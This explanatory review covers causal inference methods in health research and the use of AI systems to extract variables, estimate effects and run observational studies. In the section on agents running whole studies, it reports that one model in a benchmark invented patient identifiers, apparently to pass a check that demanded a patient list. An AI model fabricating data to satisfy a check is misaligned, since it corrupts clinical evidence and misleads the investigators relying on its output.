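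Requiring all three to be significant also protects against bias. If at least one test is valid, the risk of wrongly claiming an effect is at most 5%, however biased the others are, because the valid test would also have to give a false positive. In this example the third result is not significant, so the investigators could not claim an effect. However, this requirement makes real effects easy to miss. Three independent tests that each have an 80% chance of detecting an effect will all detect it only 51% of the time.

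The tests also have to address the same hypothesis. A test based on doctors' prescribing habits concerns patients whose treatment depends on their doctor, while an adjusted comparison may concern all patients. Both can test the claim that a drug affects nobody, but they don't both test whether its average effect across all patients is zero.

Rosenbaum's evidence factors are a compromise between these two rules. They are tests within one study that are nearly independent of each other and open to different biases. For example, investigators could compare smokers with non-smokers, and heavy smokers with light smokers. Something that leads people to take up smoking could bias the first comparison without biasing the second.

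If the two p-values are 0.04 and 0.03, a standard formula combines them into 0.009. A critic who rejects the first comparison completely still has to explain the 0.03 from the second. However, a gene that made people both start smoking and smoke heavily could bias both comparisons. Bhattacharya, Ocelli and Westling (2026) object in *Robust Weighted Triangulation of Causal Effects Under Model Uncertainty* that the conditions for evidence factors are often hard to justify in observational studies, and that the method tests for an effect without estimating its size.

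### Weighting analyses by how well they pass tests

Bhattacharya, Ocelli and Westling propose averaging the estimates with weights that depend on whether each analysis passes a test of its assumptions. Suppose sicker patients are more likely to get a drug, and some doctors prescribe it more readily than others. A patient who gets the drug from a reluctant doctor is probably unusually ill. If the analyst has adjusted properly for severity, the doctor's prescribing habits should no longer predict death among patients with the same treatment and recorded characteristics. If they still do, either the adjustment is inadequate or the habits affect survival through something other than the drug.

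Let βₖ be the strength of this leftover association for analysis k. It should be zero if the analysis is valid and the test can be applied to it. The weight is

wₖ = exp(−(βₖ ÷ a)²) ÷ the sum of the same expression over all the analyses

The analyst chooses *a*, which sets how sharply the weight falls as the leftover association grows. The next table assumes that *a* is 0.1, that one analysis is correct and has no leftover association, and that two are wrong.

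| Leftover association in both wrong analyses | Weight of the correct analysis | Largest possible error in the average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 96% | 4% of the largest bias |
| 0.1 | 58% | 42% of the largest bias |
| 0 | 33% | 67% of the largest bias |

The first row is an example from Bhattacharya and colleagues, who calculate that the average is off by at most about a thirtieth of the largest bias. The method doesn't require most of the analyses to be right, because the correct one can dominate the average even though it is outnumbered.

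In the last row, the wrong analyses pass every test, and a larger database would not reduce their weight. Bhattacharya and colleagues rule this out by assuming that associations don't cancel each other, though they acknowledge that near-cancellations can be fairly frequent. For example, reluctant doctors might treat sicker patients but also give better care, and the two influences on survival could roughly cancel. The test also misses some errors. If records miss a third of deaths at random, the estimated effect will be too small, but a valid adjustment will still pass. García Meixide and Ríos Insua therefore warn against reading the weights as probabilities that the analyses are valid.

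The method did well in simulations of 5,000 people. When two of three sets of adjustment variables introduced bias, the 95% intervals contained the true effect 95% of the time. Other simulations combined estimates from ordinary adjustment, an instrumental variable and the front-door method, which estimates an effect by measuring the intermediate step through which it occurs. The intervals contained the true effect 96% of the time when only the ordinary adjustment was wrong, and 93% of the time when only the front-door method was right. But every simulation included at least one correct analysis that the test could identify, which investigators can't guarantee with real data.

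Bhattacharya and colleagues also applied the method to the effect of above-average blood glucose on coronary heart disease in the Framingham Heart Study. They adjusted only for sex, to make the ordinary analysis doubtful.

| Analysis | Increase in risk, percentage points | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adjustment | 8.6 (4.8 to 11.5) | 0.45 |
| Front-door method, through high blood pressure | 1.1 (0.6 to 1.6) | 0.55 |
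| Education as an instrument | −312 (−1,470 to 1,109) | About 0 |
| Weighted average | 4.4 (2.6 to 6.2) | |

The method rightly discarded the instrument, which gave an impossible estimate. But the average of 4.4 points lies outside the intervals of both analyses it combines, so it is probably wrong if either analysis is right. Both analyses may well be wrong, since glucose can damage arteries without raising blood pressure, and adjusting for sex alone ignores age. When the investigators adjusted for more confounders, including age, the ordinary estimate fell to about 5 points and its weight increased. The union of the two intervals, 0.6 to 1.6 or 4.8 to 11.5, would describe the original disagreement more accurately than the average does.

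### Ranking possible causes by agreement between methods

Researchers with many possible causes may want to know which to investigate first. Gupta and De (2026), in *Multi-Method Causal Evidence Synthesis*, run eleven methods on one dataset. The methods include several kinds of regression, machine learning and tests of whether changes in one variable precede changes in another. For each pair of a possible cause and an outcome, they convert each method's result to a score between 0 and 1, then average the scores.

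In Gupta and De's main simulation, 18 of 570 pairs were truly causal. The five highest-ranked pairs were always causal, as were 96% of the top ten. Gupta and De had expected the combined score to beat the best single method, but it did not. On a measure of accuracy and completeness for the top ten, the combined score was 0.69, compared with 0.71 for one form of regression and 0.68 for a count of the methods that found something. Combining methods has an advantage because different methods did best in different simulations, and an analyst can't know in advance which one to choose.

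The ranking also relied on Gupta and De specifying which variables were possible causes and which were outcomes. With this information, the method's top five pairs were all correct in five of the six published networks used for testing. Without it, only one to three of the top five were correct.

Eleven methods run on one dataset can be separate lines of evidence with respect to some sources of error but not others. Gupta and De found that the methods' scores had an average correlation of only 0.13 across repeated simulations. This suggests that the methods respond differently to random variation, so averaging their scores gives a more stable result. But a bias that raises every method's score in every dataset would not show up in this correlation.

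Gupta and De acknowledge that a hidden confounder could give a false pair a high score. In their simulation with hidden common causes, essentially no false pairs reached a score of 0.4, but stronger confounding could give a different result. They describe the score as a way to choose hypotheses to investigate, not as proof of causation.

Analyses of one dataset can be separate lines of evidence if they handle the suspected bias differently, as the ordinary and sibling comparisons did in the Swedish paracetamol study. Gupta and De use eleven methods, but none is a sibling comparison, and they leave instrumental variables and difference-in-differences for future work. Agreement among their methods is therefore little better evidence against unmeasured confounding than a single result.

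### A judgement instead of a number

Some evidence can't be included in an average. *The Burden of Proof studies* introduced a numerical method for combining studies of health risks. The paper acknowledges that the method can't directly include chemical experiments and that some weaknesses in a study's design are hard to turn into variables.

*The GALENOS approach to triangulating evidence* (Tonia, Higgins and colleagues, 2026) describes a structured alternative for mental health research. Reviewers summarise human and animal studies separately and include their judgements about the source and direction of each bias. A panel of clinicians, researchers, methodologists and people who have had mental illness then discusses the evidence. The people who prepared the summaries answer questions but don't take part in the decision, which makes it harder for them to defend a conclusion they have already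 reached.

One panel considered whether drugs that increase dopamine activity reduce anhedonia, the loss of pleasure, in people with depression. It concluded that the evidence was consistent with dopamine playing a role but was not strong evidence that these drugs work better than others, and it recommended developing better ways to measure anhedonia in people and animals. An average of rat behaviour and patients' questionnaire scores could not have conveyed these conclusions or the recommendation.

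The process takes a lot of time and expertise. It is also largely untested, since the GALENOS team had held only three such meetings. Panels can keep asking for more data and never decide, so Tonia and colleagues recommend postponing a conclusion only if the evidence is highly ambiguous and new data are likely to help.

Supporters of numerical methods object more basically that checklist ratings of study quality are subjective and often ignore the direction and size of the bias, as *Quantifying and addressing the prevalence and bias of study designs* argues. Knowing that a study has a "serious" risk of confounding doesn't help much without knowing whether confounding could explain a 5% difference in risk or a 50% one. The GALENOS panels do consider direction, but two panels could agree about every bias and still reach different conclusions because they weighed the biases differently.

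The numerical methods also rely on judgement, but they make that judgement easier to see and challenge. In the beta-carotene calculation above, a critic who thinks the expected bias of 0.15 is too large can replace it with 0.05 and see that the relative risk becomes 0.87. A panel could allow the same challenge by writing down, before it sees the results, how large it expects each bias to be. If its members can't agree on even a rough figure, a precise pooled estimate would hide their disagreement.

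## Causal claims produced with AI

A causal claim is AI-derived if an AI system chose, ran or interpreted the analysis, or produced the variables used in it. Each of these uses can fix some weaknesses of observational research, but it also requires investigators to trust something new.

| Use of AI | What it can improve | What investigators must newly assume | What it leaves unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
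| Extracting variables from notes | Adjustment for confounders missing from coded data | The variable is accurate and describes the patient before treatment | Confounding by anything nobody wrote down |
| Estimating effects with machine learning | Adjustment for complex patterns in recorded data | The model has learned those patterns correctly | Confounding by anything nobody recorded |
| Designing and running studies | Speed, and complete records of the analysis | The system understood the protocol and the database | Gaps and biases in the data |
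| Combining published results | The number of studies covered | The system read each result correctly | Biases in the studies, and selective publication |

### Variables extracted from clinical notes

Doctors often record a patient's frailty, or their reason for withholding a drug, only in free text. A language model can turn these notes into variables that an analysis can adjust for. *TRIALSCOPE* (Schneider, 2025) describes a system that extracted data from the text of medical records and reproduced the results of lung and pancreatic cancer trials.

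The main danger is that a variable meant to describe patients before treatment may contain information from afterwards. Fujita and Hattori (2026), in *Information Set Emulation*, give the invented example of a note saying that a patient looked frail before treatment and improved after it. If the drug works, a frailty score based on the whole note will make treated patients seem less frail than they were at the start. They will then be compared with untreated patients who have the same score but started out fitter, which hides part of the benefit.

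The data alone can't reveal this problem. The next table applies percentages from one of Fujita and Hattori's examples to 1,000 patients.

| Feature extracted from notes | Treated patients with the outcome | Untreated patients with the outcome | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | 30 of 100 (30%) | 40 of 400 (10%) | 20 points |
| Present | 280 of 400 (70%) | 40 of 100 (40%) | 30 points |
| Everyone | 310 of 500 (62%) | 80 of 500 (16%) | 46 points |

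If the feature describes patients before treatment and is the only confounder, the analyst should adjust for it, and treatment raises the risk by 25 points. If treatment causes the feature and nothing confounds the comparison, the analyst shouldn't adjust for it, and the effect is 46 points. If the feature reflects the outcome and an unrecorded factor influenced who got treated, the same figures are compatible with a 17-point reduction in risk. A larger database would not show which answer is right.

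Fujita and Hattori therefore propose recording four times for each feature: when the fact was true, when someone measured it, when it entered the record, and when the treating doctor could have known it. The last one matters because a fact that the doctor didn't know can't explain the choice of treatment. Investigators should also keep the sentence each feature came from and the exact version of the model and prompt. They can check a feature by hiding everything in the note about what happened after treatment and extracting the feature again. If the value changes materially, the feature isn't safe to use as a baseline variable.

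They simulated 1,000 datasets of 1,000 patients each, with a true treatment effect of 0.644.

| Variables used for adjustment | Average estimate |
|---|---|
| Coded data only, without the doctor's judgement | 1.391 |
| A feature that leaks information from after treatment | 0.164 |
| All AI-derived features, without checks | 0.140 |
| Coded data plus a checked pre-treatment feature | 0.657 |

The checked feature worked well partly because the simulation made it accurate. With moderate extraction errors, the estimate was too high by 0.266. All the data were artificial, so the results show how much damage leakage can do but not how common it is in real hospitals.

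The prompt is also an analytic choice. An investigator who sees the estimated effect can keep rewriting the prompt until the result looks right, so Fujita and Hattori would not treat such an analysis as confirmatory without a separate test, such as one on new data.

### Estimating effects with machine learning

Analysts usually adjust for variables they have chosen, whereas a deep learning model can use a patient's whole recorded history. Fan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating bias in target trial emulation for heart failure*, tested whether using the whole history brings observational results closer to trial results. They used British health records to study beta-blockers and digoxin in heart failure. In trials, beta-blockers reduced deaths and digoxin had no effect on them.

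The investigators compared people who started each drug with people who didn't, and used four methods to adjust for differences between the groups. Three methods used the same 39 variables. One of these, targeted maximum likelihood estimation, models both treatment and outcome and needs only one of the models to be correct. The fourth method used a Transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, to process everything recorded before treatment. The table gives hazard or risk ratios for death within two years.

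| Method | Beta-blockers | Digoxin |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised trials | 0.69 (0.54 to 0.88) | 0.99 (0.91 to 1.07) |
| No adjustment | 1.13 (1.06 to 1.21) | 2.05 (1.92 to 2.20) |
| Propensity score matching | 1.03 (0.93 to 1.13) | 1.29 (1.17 to 1.43) |
| Inverse probability weighting | 1.18 (1.08 to 1.28) | 2.30 (2.04 to 2.60) |
| Targeted maximum likelihood | 1.06 (1.02 to 1.11) | 1.28 (1.25 to 1.30) |
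| Deep learning | 1.16 (1.03 to 1.28) | 1.44 (1.30 to 1.59) |

All four methods missed the benefit of beta-blockers and made digoxin look harmful. The deep learning model distinguished treated from untreated patients better than the standard one did, so it had captured extra information about who got the drugs, but its estimates were no closer to the trial results.

The investigators then simulated treatment and deaths using five recorded illnesses as the confounders. The true ratio was 0.61, and deep learning gave 0.64. When they left two of the illnesses off the analyst's list, inverse probability weighting gave 0.78, but the deep learning estimate stayed the same because both illnesses were still in the records the model used. Deep learning can therefore protect against an analyst overlooking a confounder, but only if the confounder was recorded.

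This was a hard test, because comparisons of users with non-users are prone to confounding by indication. Many of the more successful emulations described earlier compared two active drugs.

### Agents that run whole studies

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools, such as a database and a programming environment, to carry out a task in many steps. *Can LLM Agents Generate Real-World Evidence?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) introduced RWE-bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce 162 published observational studies that used MIMIC-IV, a database of emergency and intensive care patients at a Boston hospital. For each study, the agent receives the methods, writes code to select the patients and analyse the data, and answers questions about the results. It succeeds if it answers every multiple-choice question correctly and matches the direction and statistical significance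 of the published findings.

The best of six models, Claude Sonnet 4, succeeded on 39.9% of the tasks, and the best open-weight model, MiniMax-M2.1, succeeded on 30.4%. Success also depended heavily on the software that managed the model's tools and memory. GPT-4.1 succeeded on 30.9% of tasks with one system but 1.2% with another, where it often stopped after the first answer to ask whether it should continue.

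Many errors were about which patients belonged in the study. One protocol excluded patients with "malignant cancer", and models differed on whether this covered someone with a history of breast cancer. The smallest model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, produced 88 invalid patient groups, 27 of which contained made-up patient identifiers. It apparently made these up to pass a check that required a patient list before it could answer questions.

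Stronger models have appeared since, so these success rates probably understate what agents can do now. The REPEAT project showed that human teams don't reproduce every study either. The benchmark scores agents on whether they match the published answer, so an agent can succeed by reproducing a confounded result.

EmulatRx, a newer system published in *Nature Communications* in July 2026, divides the work between five agents. Weill Cornell Medicine's *AI Research Team Could Streamline Clinical Trial Design* describes a supervisor, an agent that reviews past trials, one that finds suitable patients in health records, one that checks the medicine and one that does the statistics. In tests on conditions including heart failure, septic shock and Alzheimer's disease, the system reproduced many known treatment effects, though the announcement gives no figures. Experts can pause it and correct its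 decisions. Its developers say it needs testing in other health systems before clinical use.

*TrialGenie* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes the team's earlier system, which has the same five roles and revises a trial's protocol repeatedly until it is satisfactory. The system can also calculate how each eligibility rule affects the result. These features are useful for planning a randomised trial, which will test the final design on new patients. But if investigators reported the estimate from the revised protocol as evidence of an effect, they would have chosen the study design after seeing its results.

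### Code that runs but studies the wrong patients

Hospital databases are often harder to use than MIMIC-IV. They may have several tables that seem to record the same treatment, and local rules for linking patients. In *VirtualTrialHarness*, Li, Feng and colleagues (2026) describe a Mayo Clinic system that gives an AI agent written instructions about such local rules at the step where it needs them. They tested it on 24 study protocols in artificial databases, running each protocol twice in each database. In the three more complex databases, 95.1% of runs produced five correct outputs, including the list of eligible patients. The figure was 60.4% when the agent had to search the same instructions itself, and 0% when it had no local instructions.

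In the largest database, which had 1,024 tables, they compared the system with adapted versions of EmulatRx and another system, HealthFlow.

| System | Code ran successfully | All outputs correct |
|---|---|---|
| VirtualTrialHarness | 46 of 48 | 44 of 48 |
| HealthFlow, adapted | 41 of 48 | 1 of 48 |
| EmulatRx, adapted | 23 of 48 | 0 of 48 |

The developers of VirtualTrialHarness designed the test and adapted the other systems, so the gap may be smaller elsewhere. The finding that code can run and still be wrong is more general. Often the code ran without an error but selected no patients. An empty list is easy to notice, but one drawn from the wrong treatment table may look normal. *An agentic AI framework connecting language models to electronic health records* likewise warns that errors in translating a protocol into code may go unnoticed until late in the analysis.

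Corrections can also introduce new errors. After the investigators clarified one requirement in each task, 19 incorrect runs of VirtualTrialHarness became correct, but 11 correct runs became incorrect.

These tests assess whether the agent selected the right patients, not whether the resulting comparison would be free of confounding. The TrialCalibre proposal would go further by having agents check each study's method against a completed trial.

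### Testing the analysis with planted faults

*Automated Synthesis and Adversarial Validation of Executable Causal Research Pipelines* (Girshovitz, Zeltzer and Gilad-Bachrach, 2026) describes ARA, a system that tries to find faults before it analyses real data. One agent writes a protocol and another challenges its assumptions for at least two rounds. The system then creates artificial datasets with a known effect. All the assumptions hold in one dataset, and in up to three others the system deliberately breaks an assumption, for example by giving two regions different trends in a difference-in-differences study. The analysis code should recover the known effect and detect the planted fault.

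The investigators tested ARA on 33 published studies, using a precise and a vague version of each question. For comparison, they asked a single model to write the analysis directly. In 66 attempts, the direct approach once gave a confidence interval on the opposite side of zero from the published one. ARA never did, but one error is too few to show that ARA is safer.

ARA failed to give a confidence interval for 11 of the precise questions and 13 of the vague ones, compared with 7 and 5 for the direct approach. Some of these were ordinary failures, but in others ARA had concluded that the data lacked something essential, such as a valid instrument. Declining to estimate an effect can be correct, though the investigators say experts still need to check the reasons. ARA's estimates were closer to the published ones than the direct approach's for precise questions, but further away for vague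 ones. ARA cost about $12 to $13 per question, and the direct approach about 15 cents.

Planted faults test only for the kinds of problems that the system generates. They show whether the code can detect those faults, but they can't show whether the real data has a problem the code can't detect, such as an unmeasured confounder.

### Combining published results

Language models can also read thousands of papers and compare results from different study designs. Shi, Zhao and colleagues (2025) describe such a system in *Evidence triangulator*. Their 2024 preprint, *A Large Language Model Approach to Extracting Causal Evidence across Study Designs*, reports how accurately several models extracted findings from titles and abstracts. The models did better when they identified the exposure and outcome first and the relationship between them in a second step. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the best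 model in the two-step test scored 0.82 for the direction of the effect and 0.96 for its statistical significance. It therefore got roughly one direction in five or six wrong, even among findings where it had correctly identified the exposure and outcome.

The team's worked example was the question of whether salt raises blood pressure. The system found 1,931 relevant results in 325 randomised trials, 3 Mendelian randomisation studies and 554 other observational studies. It weighed results showing an increase, no change or a decrease, and produced a convergence score of 0.313 in favour of salt raising blood pressure. The preprint describes this as moderate evidence in one place and low in another, so it is unclear how a reader should use the score.

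The direction of an effect is easy to get wrong here because most of the trials reduced salt intake, while most of the observational studies looked at higher intake. A trial in which less salt lowered blood pressure agrees with a cohort in which more salt was associated with higher blood pressure, even though one result is a decrease and the other an increase.

A score based on the direction and significance of results also can't distinguish a small study that missed a real effect from strong evidence of no effect. Suppose salt raises blood pressure, but each study has a 50% chance of detecting it. About half the results will show no significant change, however many studies there are. The system also treats study design as a guide to bias. Judging which way a particular study's biases would push its result is central to triangulation, but an abstract rarely contains enough information to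 do this.

*Diagnosing Structural Failures in LLM-Based Evidence Extraction for Meta-Analysis* (Tan and D'Souza) points out that a synthesis requires linking each result to the right variables and methods, which is harder than recognising individual terms. *Large language models for systematic reviews* (Lai, Sousa-Pinto and colleagues) found that published reports usually describe good performance but rarely include safeguards that readers can verify.

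### Agents that share the same blind spots

A team of agents may be one model with several sets of instructions, even if it looks like a group of independent experts. In the tests of VirtualTrialHarness, a single model played all five roles in turn. In ARA, the agents that write, audit and repair the code all use the same model.

Suppose each reviewer catches 80% of serious errors. Three independent reviewers would together miss 0.8% of them (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). Three reviewers who all miss the same errors would together miss 20%, no better than one. Agents with different instructions probably fall in between, because a model told to look for faults can find some that it missed while writing the code.

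Using another company's model may help, but different models can misread an ambiguous protocol in the same way. Li, He and colleagues also tested how well models judge whether patients met a study's criteria. GPT-5, the model they chose for this task, rejected 91% of ineligible patients on average, but in an asthma study it also rejected about half of the eligible ones. Even agents with no errors in common would share a source of bias if they all used the same health records.

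### Cheap searches and ready-made explanations

An investigator could run 1,000 analyses at 15 cents each for $150. Suppose that 20 of the 1,000 tested effects are real, that each analysis of a real effect has an 80% chance of detecting it, and that 5% of the other 980 analyses are significant by chance. The investigator would get 16 true findings and 49 false ones. If bias raised the false-positive rate to 35%, as in the earlier calibration example, there would be 343 false findings, and only about one in 22 significant results would be true.

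A language model can also supply a biological explanation for each of them. In the earlier table on mechanisms, such an explanation raised the probability of a real effect only from 0.20 to 0.27. If a model can write a convincing explanation every time, having one is no evidence that the effect is real, and the probability stays at 0.20.

Asking a model to explain an effect is more informative if investigators first ask for the expected direction, before giving it any results, and then ask for the best explanation of the opposite effect. If the two explanations are equally convincing, neither should count as evidence. The model may still help find experiments that tested a step in the mechanism, provided that someone checks that the experiments exist and that the model described their findings correctly.

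### Mass-produced papers

Open health data already make it easy to produce many similar papers. Suchak, Aliu and colleagues (2025), in *Explosion of formulaic research articles*, searched for papers that linked a single factor to a single health condition using NHANES, a large American health survey. They found an average of 4 a year from 2014 to 2021, but 190 in 2024 up to 9 October. Of 28 reported associations with depression, only 13 remained statistically significant after they corrected for the number of associations tested. The surge followed the spread of AI writing tools, but the count doesn't show how many of the papers used them.

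Mendelian randomisation studies are just as easy to mass-produce. In *Reclaiming mendelian randomization from the deluge of papers and misleading findings*, Stender, Gellert-Kristensen and Davey Smith (2024) complained of a flood of misleading papers. Publishers including Frontiers and PLOS have since tightened their screening of papers based on open health datasets.

Mass-produced cohort and genetic analyses of the same question can mislead researchers who triangulate evidence, because they may look like two lines of evidence. If authors publish only the pairs that agree, the agreement results from how they selected the pairs.

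### The case for automated checks

The same low costs could make good practice routine. Fewer than a third of the 237 target trial emulations described in the first section used statistical methods to assess unmeasured confounding. At ARA's price, testing the analysis code of all 237 with planted faults would cost about $3,000, excluding experts' time to review the results. An agent could also run every negative control and sensitivity analysis in a registered plan, including those that investigators might skip because they are tedious or might weaken the result.

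*Integrating Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI) into Biostatistical Workflows for Trial Emulation* (2026), a conference abstract, reports that AI made the work about 80% more efficient. The team spent much of the saved time on quality control, sensitivity analyses and review by specialists in cancer and epidemiology.

Agents could also reduce the incomplete reporting that the REPEAT project found. An agent can save its code, the version of the data and every analysis it ran, including those with null results. A reader who sees that an investigator tested 1,000 associations can discount the 65 significant ones. This protection works only if the investigator registers the plan before the search begins and publishes the whole record, because the other 935 results are easy to delete.

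## How much evidence is enough

A complete record of an AI system's analyses lets readers discount the results that chance would explain, but they still have to judge whether the remaining evidence is strong enough for the decision they face. A journal editor decides whether authors may write that a drug "reduces" deaths, a scientist decides whether to believe that claim, and a doctor or regulator decides whether to act on it. These decisions can require different amounts of evidence. The FDA, for example, acted on a possible link when it began changing the paracetamol label, while acknowledging that nobody had established cause and effect.

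### When to act

Let p be the probability that an effect is real. Let B be the benefit of acting if it is real, and H the harm of acting if it is not, both measured in the same units and compared with doing nothing. The expected value of acting is

pB − (1 − p)H

Acting is better than doing nothing if this is greater than zero, which happens when

p > H ÷ (H + B)

Suppose health records suggest that a painkiller damages the kidneys, and an equally good alternative exists. Switching patients from a harmless drug causes a little inconvenience (H = 1), but switching them from a harmful one prevents serious illness (B = 10). The threshold is 1 ÷ (1 + 10), or about 0.09. Now suppose a drug might prevent a disease in healthy people but can cause serious bleeding. If it doesn't prevent the disease, patients risk bleeding for no benefit (H = 4). If it does, the net benefit after accounting for bleeding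 is small (B = 1). The threshold is 4 ÷ (4 + 1), or 0.8.

In the earlier calculation about agreement between studies, one positive study raised the probability of a real effect from 0.2 to 0.5. That probability would justify switching painkillers but not giving healthy people the preventive drug. A second positive study with an independent error would raise it to 0.8, which only equals the threshold for the preventive drug, so a third positive study would be needed to exceed it.

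The painkiller example also shows that the formula can mislead if the starting probability is too high. A starting probability of 0.2 is already above the 0.09 threshold, so the switch would be justified under the rule before anyone had done a study. Most suspected side effects are much less likely than that to be real. If the starting probability were 0.01, one positive study would raise it only to about 0.04.

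The threshold also depends on the size of the effect. If the painkiller harms a tenth as many people as first thought, B falls from 10 to 1 and the threshold rises from 0.09 to 0.5.

A third option is often to wait for a better study. Suppose the probability is 0.85, and a trial would settle the question but delay treatment long enough to lose a fifth of the benefit. For the preventive drug, acting now has an expected value of 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 4 = 0.25, while waiting has one of 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68. Waiting is better, even though the evidence has passed the threshold for acting. For the painkiller, acting now is worth 8.35 and waiting is worth 6.8, so it is better to switch patients immediately.

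The same claim can therefore be strong enough for one decision and too weak for another. A 70-year-old who is getting the shingles vaccine to prevent shingles doesn't much need to know whether it also prevents dementia. A health service that would buy the vaccine only to prevent dementia needs much better evidence. Someone deciding whether to fund a trial may need very little evidence. If a wasted trial costs 1 unit and confirming a real effect is worth 50, the trial is worth funding when the claim has more than a 2% chance of being true, so a person who thinks the claim is probably false can still reasonably support the trial.

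### Believing a claim, and publishing it in causal language

Scientists who accept a claim usually don't know what other people will do with it, so they can't work out H and B. Williamson counts a causal claim as established only when it is safe to treat as settled. This standard is rightly demanding, because mistakes spread when other people build on them. Companies ran several large trials of HDL-raising drugs partly because so many researchers believed that HDL protects the heart.

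The threshold for publishing concerns wording. Many medical journals have reserved causal language for randomised trials, so observational researchers write that a drug "was associated with" fewer deaths. In 2024 Issa Dahabreh and Kirsten Bibbins-Domingo, the editor-in-chief of *JAMA*, proposed in that journal that authors could use causal language in some observational studies of treatments and policies. Authors would have to answer six questions:

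1. What is the causal question?
2. What quantity would answer it?
3. What is the study design?
4. What causal assumptions does the study make?
5. How can the data answer the question, in principle and in practice?
6. Is a causal interpretation tenable?

The argument for this change is that "associated with" often hides the purpose of a study. Investigators who adjust for twenty confounders are trying to estimate an effect, and readers can judge the attempt better if the paper states that aim. The main objection is that readers will remember the conclusion and forget the assumptions. For example, if investigators conclude that a drug prevents deaths provided that no important confounder is missing, newspaper headlines will leave out that condition.

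A paper could answer all six questions well and still leave a reader with a probability of only 0.5 that its causal claim is true. Whether a paper may use causal language is therefore a poor guide to whether doctors should act on its findings.

### GRADE and IARC

Panels that write clinical guidelines often use GRADE, a system for rating certainty in a body of evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. Randomised trials start at high, and non-randomised studies have traditionally started at low. The panel lowers the rating for problems such as bias, imprecision and inconsistent results. It can raise the rating if the effect is large, if higher doses have larger effects, or if the likely confounding would have hidden the effect.

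GRADE also lets non-randomised studies start at high certainty if the panel assesses them with ROBINS-I, a tool for comparing each study with a hypothetical trial. The panel then usually lowers the rating by two levels because of possible confounding, so the studies often end up at low certainty anyway.

Other groups have adapted these rules. The National Academies' *Triangulation in Environmental Epidemiology for EPA Human Health Assessments* (2022) describes a workshop where Hanna Boogaard presented a review of 350 observational studies of traffic pollution. The reviewers started their rating at moderate because cohort and case-control studies had three of the four design features they looked for, lacking only controlled exposure. Boogaard also noted that GRADE lowers the rating for inconsistent results but does not raise it for consistent ones. This is a drawback for triangulation, because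 agreement between studies with different biases may be the best evidence available.

The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) classifies substances and other exposures by the strength of the evidence that they cause cancer.

| IARC group | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1 | Causes cancer in humans |
| 2A | Probably causes cancer in humans |
| 2B | Possibly causes cancer in humans |
| 3 | Not classifiable |

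An exposure usually enters Group 1 because the human evidence is "sufficient", meaning experts can rule out chance, bias and confounding with reasonable confidence. Observational studies alone can meet this standard, as they must for exposures like asbestos, which nobody could ethically assign at random. Strong evidence of a cancer mechanism in exposed people, combined with sufficient evidence from animals, can also be enough. Kyle Steenland told the National Academies workshop that mechanistic studies had supported the Group 1 classification of ethylene oxide, a gas that damages DNA.

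IARC groups agents by the strength of the evidence, not the size of the risk. Tobacco smoke and processed meat are both in Group 1, although smoking is far more dangerous. A government still has to estimate H and B before it decides what to do about either.

### The FDA's standard for approving drugs

Before the FDA can approve a drug, its maker must provide "substantial evidence" that it works. By law, this evidence must come from adequate and well-controlled investigations that would allow qualified experts to conclude, fairly and responsibly, that the drug has its claimed effect. The FDA's June 2026 draft, *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products*, explains how a company can meet this standard with one such investigation plus confirmatory evidence.

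An adequate and well-controlled investigation can be observational, according to a footnote in the draft, which is mainly about trials. The agency covers observational studies in separate guidance.

When there is only one trial, the agency generally expects either strong confirmatory evidence or a highly persuasive trial. Strong confirmatory evidence could include good trials of the same drug in a closely related disease, or of similar drugs in the same disease. A highly persuasive trial has a meaningful outcome such as death, consistent results across other outcomes and groups of patients, and little missing data. If the trial is that persuasive, evidence from early-phase studies may be enough to confirm it.

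The FDA may also ask for a stricter significance level if there was little reason to expect the drug to work. At the usual level, an ineffective drug has a 2.5% chance of appearing beneficial. The next table assumes that each trial has a 90% chance of detecting a real effect.

| Probability that the drug works before the trial | Positive evidence | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | One trial, 2.5% level | 0.97 |
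| 0.1 | One trial, 2.5% level | 0.80 |
| 0.1 | One trial, 0.25% level | 0.98 |
| 0.1 | Two independent trials, 2.5% level | 0.99 |

These figures account only for chance, not bias. The FDA notes that two trials with different designs may be more persuasive than two identical ones, because an unrecognised flaw is less likely to affect both. Triangulation relies on the same reasoning. The agency also says that a good trial showing no meaningful effect could cast doubt on the positive trials unless the difference has a compelling explanation.

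Some trials have no randomised comparison group, so investigators compare the treated patients with people outside the trial. The FDA says these external controls often carry a high risk of bias but can support a claim under six conditions:

1. Doctors know the natural course of the disease well.
2. The outside patients are very similar to the treated ones.
3. Both groups receive very similar other treatments.
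4. The outcome is objective and meaningful, and investigators measure it comparably in both groups.
5. Follow-up starts at a comparable point.
6. The effect is so large that bias is unlikely to explain all of it.

The fifth condition addresses the time-zero errors described in the first section. Most effects in this field would not meet the last condition. The rise in newborn survival from about 20% to about 80% with the oxygenation device might meet it, but a drug that appeared to reduce dementia by a fifth would not.

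Records of untreated patients can also serve as confirmatory evidence. For example, if a trial finds much longer survival with a drug, registry data may show that untreated patients usually die as quickly as the trial's control group did. The FDA says these records should be separate from any data used as the trial's control group. Otherwise, the same error could affect both the main result and its confirmation.

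The legal standard is the same for every drug, but the agency applies it flexibly. For a fatal disease with no good treatment, it may accept a less strict significance level or evidence about the drug's mechanism, and it has developed this approach further in the plausible mechanism framework. A drug with greater risks may need a larger and more certain benefit. Both policies fit the action threshold, since severe unmet need raises B and serious side effects raise H.

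### Safety studies

Many serious side effects are too rare for a trial to detect, so regulators rely heavily on observational data to find them. In March 2026, the FDA announced final international guidance on such studies, *M14 General Principles on Planning, Designing, Analyzing, and Reporting of Non-interventional Studies*. It covers how to frame the question, choose the data, define the variables and deal with bias and confounding. The FDA says the recommendations also apply to observational studies of whether a drug works.

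M14 covers how to do a study well, which may make studies from different countries easier to compare. A regulator still has to decide when the results justify a warning, a restriction or a withdrawal. A withdrawal requires stronger evidence than a warning because a mistaken withdrawal usually does more harm.

### Why triangulation resists a standard rule

The workshop took place because the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) wanted to know whether it could use triangulation routinely. Kristina Thayer of the EPA said that excluding studies for a high risk of bias makes it harder to compare their strengths and weaknesses, but that triangulation is difficult to standardize.

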